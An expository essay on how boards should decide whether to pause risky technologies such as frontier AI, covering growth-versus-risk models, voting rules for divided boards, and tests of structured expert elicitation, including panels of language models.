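*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept if AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being, the limit is around 35%. Under a standard assumption that even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the limit is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if AI would also halve the death rate, because longer lives lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. A pause has no option value in this model because the risk never falls and nobody learns more about it. Jones notes that delay might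 be best if safety work could lower the risk. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pauses were optimal.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns simply by waiting. In their example, a new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the industries using the technology by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous, but only slowly, to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, but almost 60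 if it grows at 3.8%, because a more capable technology does more damage when it fails.

The case for slow adoption depends on the assumption that society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that experimenting in a few industries may be better if early use produces knowledge, and that faster adoption can be best if rules can prevent misuse. In their model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, so a board should be wary of treating a company's own timetable as evidence of the right pace.

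*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research, which is where knowledge comes from. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% during 18 months of development at full speed, but notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance from 75% to 15%.

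The result depends mainly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. If it removed none, slowing development by limiting capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would operate each dangerous model for longer. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, waiting an extra month becomes harmful after about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for further safety research to protect.

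Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. In many of his settings, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He assumes that safety researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. The best timing depends mainly on whether lessons from early systems still apply to later ones. When Gan assumes that half of the early knowledge is lost by the end and that research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to month 9.

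None of these models includes a rival who chooses how to respond, though Gan represents one by a fixed 12-month limit on delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster and can either race or move only as fast as safety progresses. If the risk is low and the firms care little about the future, they always race. At higher risks both can hold back, and over a middle range either racing or restraint can last. A board in that middle range could gain a lot from an agreement with its competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do, so the agreement would need inspections.

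Some experimental evidence supports worrying about the firm in second place. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players advanced one step if they chose safe development and one and a half if they chose unsafe. Those in the lead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who fell behind kept making them. However, an unsafe choice risked only the player's own progress, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

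### What a pause order should contain

A board can use these results to draft a better order than "stop until it is safe".

A pause should cover the steps that nobody can reverse and leave out the work that could answer the board's question. A carelessly scoped pause can slow that work. In Gan's model, a company learns about safety at only half the usual rate if all its computing power goes to customers during the pause. The pause also has to be enforceable. An inspector can check fairly easily that a company is not training new models, but Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

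The order should state a question whose answer could change the decision. For the company board, the answer must be able to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe above 4.8%. A study that could only move the estimate between 3% and 4.5% would not help the board, because it would go ahead either way. "Is the project safe?" is too vague. It is much better to ask whether the shutdown system works in 200 unannounced trials, provided the board writes down beforehand how many failures would make it stop.

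Someone has to be responsible for the answer and have a budget and access to the data. The developer usually knows most but may bear only part of the harm, so an outside assessor should at least check its work. The budget can be generous, because raising *q* from 20% to 30% is worth 8 to the company, nearly as much as the whole pause costs.

The end date should reflect how quickly the board expects to learn. Suppose it is 50% confident that a new test can work, and a workable test has a 40% chance of giving an answer each year. In the first year *q* is 20%, so the pause is worthwhile. After a year with no answer, the board should be less confident in the test, and *q* falls to 15%. That still justifies a second year, but after another year with no answer *q* falls below 11%, which is too low to justify a third. The order could therefore allow only one renewal, and the pause should end early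 if the answer arrives early. Bostrom finds that launching when tests go well and waiting when they go badly can do better than any fixed delay.

Finally, the board must state in its order what happens if nobody learns anything. A failed study doesn't change the probability, so the board should do what it would have done without the pause, which is to go ahead at 4% and stop at 10.1%. The board should lower its estimate after hearing no bad news only if someone ran a search that would probably have found the danger.

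## Voting rules and defaults for a divided board

Directors usually have to vote on whether to pause or proceed with a dangerous technology. Suppose nine directors have each studied the company's project, and each votes yes if they think it is safe and no if they think it would end in catastrophe. The board could require a bare majority, a larger majority, or a unanimous vote to go ahead.

### What a majority is worth

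The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one voter's being right doesn't change the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each director is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a board of three and 90% of the time on a board of nine.

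The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. The question of whether the project would end in catastrophe has one, even if nobody knows it yet. There may be no correct answer to how much weight the neighbours' consent deserves, and a board that votes on that has to defend its voting rule as fair rather than accurate.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that once the votes are in, confidence in the majority depends only on its margin, not on the size of the board. If every voter is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as a 2–0 majority. By the same logic, a 12–6 vote like NSABB's is as likely to be right as a 6–0 vote.

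### How large a majority to require

A wrong yes would cost this company far more than a wrong no, so a bare majority may not be enough. The required margin follows from Bayes's rule. If each director is right with probability *c*, a yes vote multiplies the odds of catastrophe by (1 − *c*)/*c*, and a no vote multiplies them by *c*/(1 − *c*), so opposite votes cancel out. Going ahead is worthwhile if the resulting odds, multiplied by the loss *L* from a catastrophe, come to less than the benefit *B* of success. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe before the vote, the board should go ahead when the margin of yes over no exceeds

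ln[*pL*/((1 − *p*)*B*)] / ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)].

With the company's payoffs of *L* = 2,000 and *B* = 100, suppose *p* is 20% and *c* is 0.7. The numerator is then the logarithm of 400/80, or 1.61, and the denominator is the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85. The margin must exceed 1.9, so a board of nine needs a vote of at least 6–3. A 5–4 vote would leave the probability of catastrophe at 9.7%, about twice the decision threshold of 4.8%, while a 6–3 vote would lower it to 1.9%.

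| Yes votes required, out of nine | Chance of approving a safe project | Chance of approving a dangerous project | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 9.9% | 33 |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% | 48 |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% | 35 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% | 16 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 3 |

Requiring a unanimous vote to approve a project would be worse here than requiring a bare majority, even though a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as success is good. A unanimity rule would block nearly every dangerous project, but also 96% of the safe ones.

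A rule requiring a lead of at least two votes is better than one requiring six votes out of nine. If two directors are away, a 5–2 vote has the same three-vote lead as a 6–3 vote, but it would fail the six-vote rule.

The formula is a special case of a theorem for voters of unequal skill, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984). The best rule gives each vote a weight of ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)], where *c* is the voter's probability of being right. A director who is right 90% of the time should get about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time, and one who is right 50% of the time should get no weight. Nitzan and Paroush also show that the decision-maker should sometimes ignore the vote. With only three directors and a starting probability of 40%, even a 3–0 vote in favour would not justify going ahead.

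*c* is the weak point, because few boards have made enough similar decisions to learn how often their members are right. If the directors are right only 60% of the time, the company needs a 7–2 vote, and at 55% it needs all nine votes. The starting probability also has to come from a source other than the directors' opinions, or the board will count them twice.

### Directors who make the same mistakes

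A secret ballot stops directors from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their judgements independent. They may have read the same report, trained in the same field or seen the same poor presentation, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of voters. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *γ*, they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.25, nine directors are worth three, and no board, however large, is worth more than four. As a rough guide, the company should treat a 6–3 vote from such a board like a 2–1 vote, which is not enough to go ahead.

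The problem is worse if everyone relies on a single source. Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the directors all rely on one safety study with a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way, their votes can establish only that the study is favourable, however many vote yes. A favourable study lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 5.9%, which is still above the threshold, so even a unanimous vote would not justify going ahead. The company would do better to pay for a second study by a different team than to add directors.

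AI advisers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses error correlations measured between openly available models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict of an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, depending on the correlation. When models are more likely to err together on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote.

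Unanimity is also suspicious if someone may have put pressure on the voters. *When consensus acquits* argues that a captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when everybody votes the same way. Under a rule that fits this argument, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

Mixing members' backgrounds can make a board's vote more accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a result by Krishna Ladha that a majority can become more accurate if different groups of voters tend to make opposite mistakes, even when some of the voters are poorly informed. A board of virologists might gain more by adding an engineer than by adding another virologist, even if the engineer knows less about viruses. But a new member who is right little more than half the time can lower the accuracy of an unweighted vote.

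### Why a veto can backfire

A cautious board might give every director a veto. If all nine vote honestly, almost no dangerous project will be approved, as the table shows. But a veto also gives directors a reason not to vote honestly.

A director who thinks the project is dangerous can change the result only if the other eight have all voted yes. Eight independent yes votes would be such strong evidence of safety that, even allowing for her own doubts, the probability of catastrophe would be about 0.07%. She should therefore vote yes. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their yes votes provide little evidence of safety.

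In the stable outcome, a worried director votes yes about 45% of the time. The board then approves 1.2% of dangerous projects, about 600 times as many as with honest voting, but still only 20% of safe ones. A project that passes has a 1.6% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 0.9% under the six-vote rule. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998, concluding that juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

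Under the six-vote rule, directors have no reason to vote against their own judgement. A director's vote matters only if the others have split 5–3 in favour, in which case her own judgement should settle the question. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that only the best fixed-majority rule makes it rational for everyone to vote on their own information. Under a bare-majority rule, for example, a director who thought the project safe would have a reason to vote no, because her yes could be decisive only in a 5–4 vote, which is too weak to justify going ahead.

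*Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) examines some remedies. The board can hold a straw vote, announce the count and then hold the binding vote. This works if members have similar values and starting beliefs, but members with extreme views may misreport their information in the straw vote. Publishing individual votes afterwards also helps, at least if the committee is large enough and its members care about being seen to have been right. Even a slight dislike of voting against one's own beliefs helps too.

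It is unclear how many directors would reason this way. Some empirical studies of juries have found that requiring unanimity improves decisions, and nine people who first discuss their evidence frankly may reach the same decision under any voting rule. A board that wants a veto anyway should at least have members write down their judgements before they know how the others will vote.

### Votes on reasons and votes on outcomes

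Suppose three directors agree that the company should pause only if the risk is above the decision threshold and a pause would reduce that risk.

| | Is the risk above the threshold? | Would a pause reduce it? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal director | Yes | No | No |
| Finance director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

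Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a pause and still rejects the pause, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure meeting some modest conditions can avoid such problems in general. The board has to choose between voting on the premises, which produces a pause here, and voting on the conclusion, which does not.

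List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* shows that whether a board should vote on the premises or on the conclusion depends on what its members are good at judging. Suppose a pause is justified only if the risk is real and a pause would reduce it, and each director is right about each premise 65% of the time. When both premises are true, a director has only a 42% chance of getting both right. A board of nine would then order the pause about 69% of the time if it voted on the premises, but only 32% if it voted on the conclusion. Voting on the premises also produces more unnecessary pauses. If the risk is real but a pause would not reduce it, the board would pause 14% of the time, compared with 3% if it voted on the conclusion.

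List's space shuttle example, by contrast, shows a danger of voting on the premises. The shuttle is safe only if every component works, and experts may rightly sense that something is wrong but disagree about what. If one suspects the seals, another the tiles and a third the software, a majority will pass each component. A vote on the premises would then clear a shuttle that all three experts think is unsafe. Boards that approve a safety case section by section should therefore also vote on the whole.

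Voting on premises is also easier to manipulate. The legal director could block the pause by pretending to believe that the risk is low. List suggests that open discussion may discourage this, because a director caught doing it will lose credibility. A sensible compromise is to agree beforehand which of the three votes will decide the matter, then take and record them all. An advisory board can send all three results to the decision-maker, who will then know that the legal director would support a pause if someone could show that it would work.

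### When several boards can act alone

Even a well-designed voting rule governs only one board. Suppose five boards could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, which would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving publication. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one board publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, nobody is selfish or biased towards action, but the step still happens because the most optimistic board decides for everyone. The more boards there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly mistaken. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains a similar problem in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid more than everyone else thought the item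 was worth. Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

They propose three kinds of remedy:

- The boards can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not end the disagreement, and it is risky if the evidence is itself the dangerous information.
- Each board can allow for the curse when it decides. A board that is about to act alone should ask what it would believe if every other board had looked at the same step and declined. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1 unit, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimated benefit above zero, but each of four should act only if its estimate is above 1.
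- The boards can defer to a law, a shared institution or a majority vote. If the five boards voted and kept to the result, the chance of a wrong approval would fall from 41% to under 1%.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If a beneficial project needs permission from five bodies and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is again a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A government that responds to the curse by requiring more approvals may block good projects instead of letting bad ones through.

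Deciding who should vote is also hard. Limiting the vote to boards capable of taking the step excludes those that thought the step too dangerous to prepare for, as well as the people it would affect. A board that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably should not vote.

The main objection is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had needed the agreement of colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record does not clearly favour their principle, but they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse corrected for it. These explanations are plausible but difficult to test. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession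 to argue against the principle. The objection seems weaker for steps that could cause a catastrophe, because one bad release could outweigh a great many useful ones.

The 41% also assumes that the boards make their errors independently. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, they will tend to go wrong together, and the chance that at least one proceeds will be closer to 10%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, though they make a majority vote less reliable.

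### Defaults and the burden of proof

A board that requires a large majority must also decide what happens when neither side gets one. Many organisations require a large majority for any change to the status quo. Suppose the company needs six votes to start a project and six to stop one. If five of the nine directors vote to stop a running project, it continues, even though such a vote implies a 37% chance of catastrophe on the earlier assumptions. The decision would depend on whether the project had begun before the board met, which gives managers a reason to begin early. The board can avoid this by always voting on whether the work should go ahead, with the same required margin. If stopping work already under way would cause losses, the board can include them in the payoffs.

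Arguments about the burden of proof are often about the starting probability or the size of the loss, and directors can argue about those directly. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best majority to require from the board's prior bias towards the status quo, its members' ability and its size. In the company's case, a starting probability of 20% puts the burden on the project's supporters, who need six of the nine votes. If the board starts from the sceptical camp's 0.12%, the objectors should bear the burden, and the project should go ahead unless at least seven directors oppose it.

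The same calculation settles a tie on a board with an even number of members, so the chair does not need a casting vote. A tied vote leaves the starting probability unchanged, so the company should stop if that probability was 20% and go ahead if it was 0.12%.

A default of "no" gives less protection than it seems to if supporters can keep bringing the project back. Under the six-vote rule, a dangerous project has a 2.5% chance of passing each time. If the directors judged it afresh at ten meetings, it would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once. The board could refuse to reconsider a project without new evidence. But a rule can also be too strict. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers proposals one after another until it adopts one, and finds that unanimity causes excessive delay while too small a majority lets poor proposals through.

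The default also affects how board members bargain. Members who would get their way in a deadlock have little reason to negotiate conditions for going ahead with the project. A board could instead default to something neither side wants for long, such as a 90-day pause followed by a second vote, provided it also specifies what happens if that vote fails.

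## Structured expert elicitation tested against known answers

A board that sets its required majority by Bayes's rule needs a starting probability that does not come from its own members. It can get one from outside experts, but their answer may depend on how it asks. In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can pull everyone else's estimate towards their own, and two people who both call an accident "unlikely" may have very different numbers in mind. Structured expert elicitation is meant to prevent both problems. Researchers have tested several versions of it on questions whose answers they knew or later learned.

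### Protocols built on feedback and discussion

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how it usually works. Each expert reads the same briefing, then privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree, where they differ and how the outliers reasoned. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

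Because the summary is anonymous, a junior scientist can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can back down without embarrassment. In a 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they did worse, and two in which they tied. That is encouraging, but eight is a small number of studies, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

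The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on a meeting instead. According to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, experts make individual judgements, then discuss them and the reasons for their differences until they reach a consensus. The facilitator asks them to agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal view. But the agreed distribution can hide deep disagreement, so a board that uses SHELF should also ask for the individual judgements.

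IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the questions and answer them privately. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They then see one another's answers, clear up any differences in how they read the question and challenge one another's evidence. Finally, they each give a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without requiring the experts to agree.

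Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the events had happened. The group averages almost always beat the individuals, and both improved when participants answered again after discussion. Because the same people answered both times, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from answering again.

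Hemming and colleagues also cite research showing that, in many fields, years of experience and peer recommendations do not predict who will judge well under uncertainty. A board that hires the most eminent expert may therefore do worse than one that averages the judgments of a varied group.

### How Cooke's model turns answers into weights

The protocols above usually weight every expert equally. The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions.

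For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance that it is below the second (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third (the 95th percentile). The first and third numbers therefore form a 90% range.

The calibration questions come from the experts' own field. In a study for the World Health Organization (WHO), one question asked for the share of vegetables imported in 2010 by the region where that share was highest. The experts are not expected to know such figures and are not allowed to look them up. The questions test whether the width of the experts' ranges matches how little they know.

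An expert's first score is for statistical accuracy. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, set out the formula for measuring how far an expert falls short of this. If *pᵢ* is the expected share in each interval and *sᵢ* is the observed share, the discrepancy is

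*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

With *N* calibration questions and four intervals, 2*NI* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over a range that covers everybody's answers. An estimate that between 0% and 100% of vegetables were imported is accurate but useless. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

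The organisers multiply each expert's two scores, give no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and scale the remaining products to add up to 100%. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score.

Suppose the company board consults a careful expert and a confident one, who each answer ten calibration questions. The true value falls outside the careful expert's 90% range on two questions and outside the confident expert's on four. The confident expert's ranges are much narrower, and we assume this makes him three times as informative.

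| | Careful expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 73% | 27% |

If the careful expert's distribution for the risk of catastrophe has a mean of 6% and the confident expert's has a mean of 2%, weighting them equally gives 4.0%. That is below the company's decision threshold of 4.8%, so the board goes ahead. Weighting them by performance gives 4.9%, which is just above the threshold, so the board stops.

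Accuracy affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. If six true values had fallen outside the confident expert's ranges, three on each side, his accuracy score would have been about 0.002 and his weight less than 1%. The cut-off can also leave a single expert with all the weight, which according to Colson and colleagues happens in about a third of applications. A board that expected to hear from a panel may then, in effect, hear from one person.

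### Performance weights against equal weights

A board seldom learns the answer to its own question in time to test the experts' weights, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, using every possible division of the calibration questions (1,022 for a study with ten questions). *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 45 of the 62 studies, or about 73%. Some of the studies were not independent because they were parts of one larger study with the same experts. After Colson and Cooke removed these and the studies that were also in their own data, performance weights beat equal weights in 31 of the remaining 40.

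They then tested 33 newer studies, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights won in 26. They won in 32 when the same questions were used for both, so that easier test can overstate their advantage. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the harder test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

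In the 49 studies, performance weights improved on equal weights by producing much narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score on the withheld questions was slightly lower, 0.43 compared with 0.54, but both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Narrower ranges help a board only if the equal-weight range includes its decision threshold.

The WHO study tested structured elicitation on a larger scale and under worse conditions. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, studied which foods caused 11 diseases in 14 parts of the world, many of which had little data. The WHO invited 100 experts, of whom 73 completed the study, and newly trained interviewers questioned them by phone or video call. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 62% of cases. Aspinall,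 Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, give slightly different figures for the same exercise, reporting 72 experts and better results from performance weights in 69% of 112 panels.

Neither percentage is strong evidence for performance weights. The researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and many experts sat on several panels, so the panels were not independent. Only 4 of the 72 individual experts had an accuracy score above 5%, the usual limit for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Aspinall and colleagues think the remote interviews are a plausible reason. Averaging each panel's distributions with equal weights still raised accuracy to an acceptable level, because the averages were much wider than the individual experts' ranges. Performance weights then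 recovered much of the informativeness lost by averaging. A board should therefore be very wary of relying on one expert's range, even if it cannot score the expert.

### Objections to performance weighting

Scores based on only ten or so calibration questions are unstable. In the company's example, suppose that one true value had been below the careful expert's 5th percentile instead of just above her median. Her accuracy would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.31 and her weight from 73% to 51%. The pooled risk would have been 4.0%, and the board would have gone ahead because of a single question about something other than that risk.

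Real panels have the same problem. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every set of 13. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of them had all the weight under some sets and none under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but not the weights of any particular panel. In a study called San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on withheld questions, however many the researchers withheld. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers run this check on each new panel and consider equal weights if performance weights fail it.

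Some critics have found a smaller advantage or none. Robert Clemen withheld one calibration question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that withholding one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. If weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two get equal weight and their pooled chance of tails is 50%. Now withhold one toss that landed tails. The first expert's record looks better without it, so she gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails for the withheld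 toss falls to 32%. Withholding a toss that landed heads has the reverse effect, so the weights always shift toward the expert who predicts the withheld toss worse. This example shows that Clemen's test can understate the value of performance weights, but not by how much in real studies.

Another objection is that differences between experts may be mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

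This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at calibration questions, but much weaker evidence that they will be better at the board's question. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) argues that the method is poorly suited to existential risk, because nobody can score experts on events without precedent.

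Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable tests of his own model, which is a reason for some caution, although the data are public and critics have used them.

### Equal weights and whole distributions

Performance weighting may also add less than the simpler step of asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a single number: averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their equally weighted distributions, and taking the median of their performance-weighted distributions. Averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as equal weighting did and 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did. Pooling whole distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by about 32%, and adding performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

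One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the two pooled distributions were close to the true answer of 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average substantially. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that experts seem to make extreme errors so often that averaging more single-number forecasts may not bring the result closer to any stable value.

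Organisers can also go wrong by averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a confident answer that both experts consider unlikely. In Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, this method failed the 5% accuracy test in 18 of 33 panels. IDEA's developers still recommend it as a simple option. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed and says that averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights may perform better. Given the 33-panel results, a board should prefer to average the distributions.

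Performance weighting also has drawbacks. Writing good calibration questions requires thorough knowledge of the subject, and Cooke and his colleagues recommend interviewing experts individually or in a supervised meeting. A board with a month to decide would lose fairly little by pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, but a board that consults the same experts every year has more reason to measure their accuracy.

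### Panels of language models

Elicitation would be much cheaper if language models could replace the experts. Lorenz and Fritz had models play five specialists, including a malware engineer and a threat analyst, with another model as the facilitator.

The researchers tested the panel on three sets of cybersecurity tasks for which others had already measured the success rates of AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played the specialists, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and tasks, so the panels were relying on prior knowledge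 of the agents.

These results are impressive, but the task was much easier than a board's. The panel had to place one agent among many similar ones whose results it was given. The test also used only one round, so it did not show that Delphi's feedback improves a model's estimates. The models' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

On questions with no known answer, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the models with people. When asked how much AI would help someone write malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. Agreement was worse for distant forecasts. The models' medians for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' 120 millimetres. For 2300, one model's median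 was 2.6 times the other's.

Five specialists played by one model are also not five independent advisers. On a set of questions about ransomware, the answers from different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same specialist, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. A board that saw only one model's final answers would mistake them for near-agreement among independent experts. Newer models may give better estimates, but a board should still use several models and look at their first-round answers.

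For now, a model panel seems most useful for rehearsing a human one. In the ransomware study, most of the model panellists misread a question about the size of ransom payments, multiplying the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim would pay. The researchers found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasons, and rewording the question mostly closed the gap with the human panel. Such a flaw is much easier to fix if it is found before 20 experts have answered. Models can also repeat an exercise when new evidence arrives, which could help a board decide whether a pause should continue.

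### What a board should ask for

A board should ask to see every expert's answer, under a code name if necessary. Suppose ten experts' estimates of the risk to the company's project average 4%. All ten might have said 4%, or nine might have said 1% and one 31%. The average is just below the threshold in both cases, but in the second the board should first find out what the expert who said 31% knows.

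Experts should give a range with each answer, so the board can tell a well-supported 4% from a guess. The board should also see their answers from before and after the discussion, because a group can converge by learning something or by giving in to pressure. Written reasons help the board tell which happened, because an expert who moved from 10% to 3% should be able to name the fact or argument responsible.

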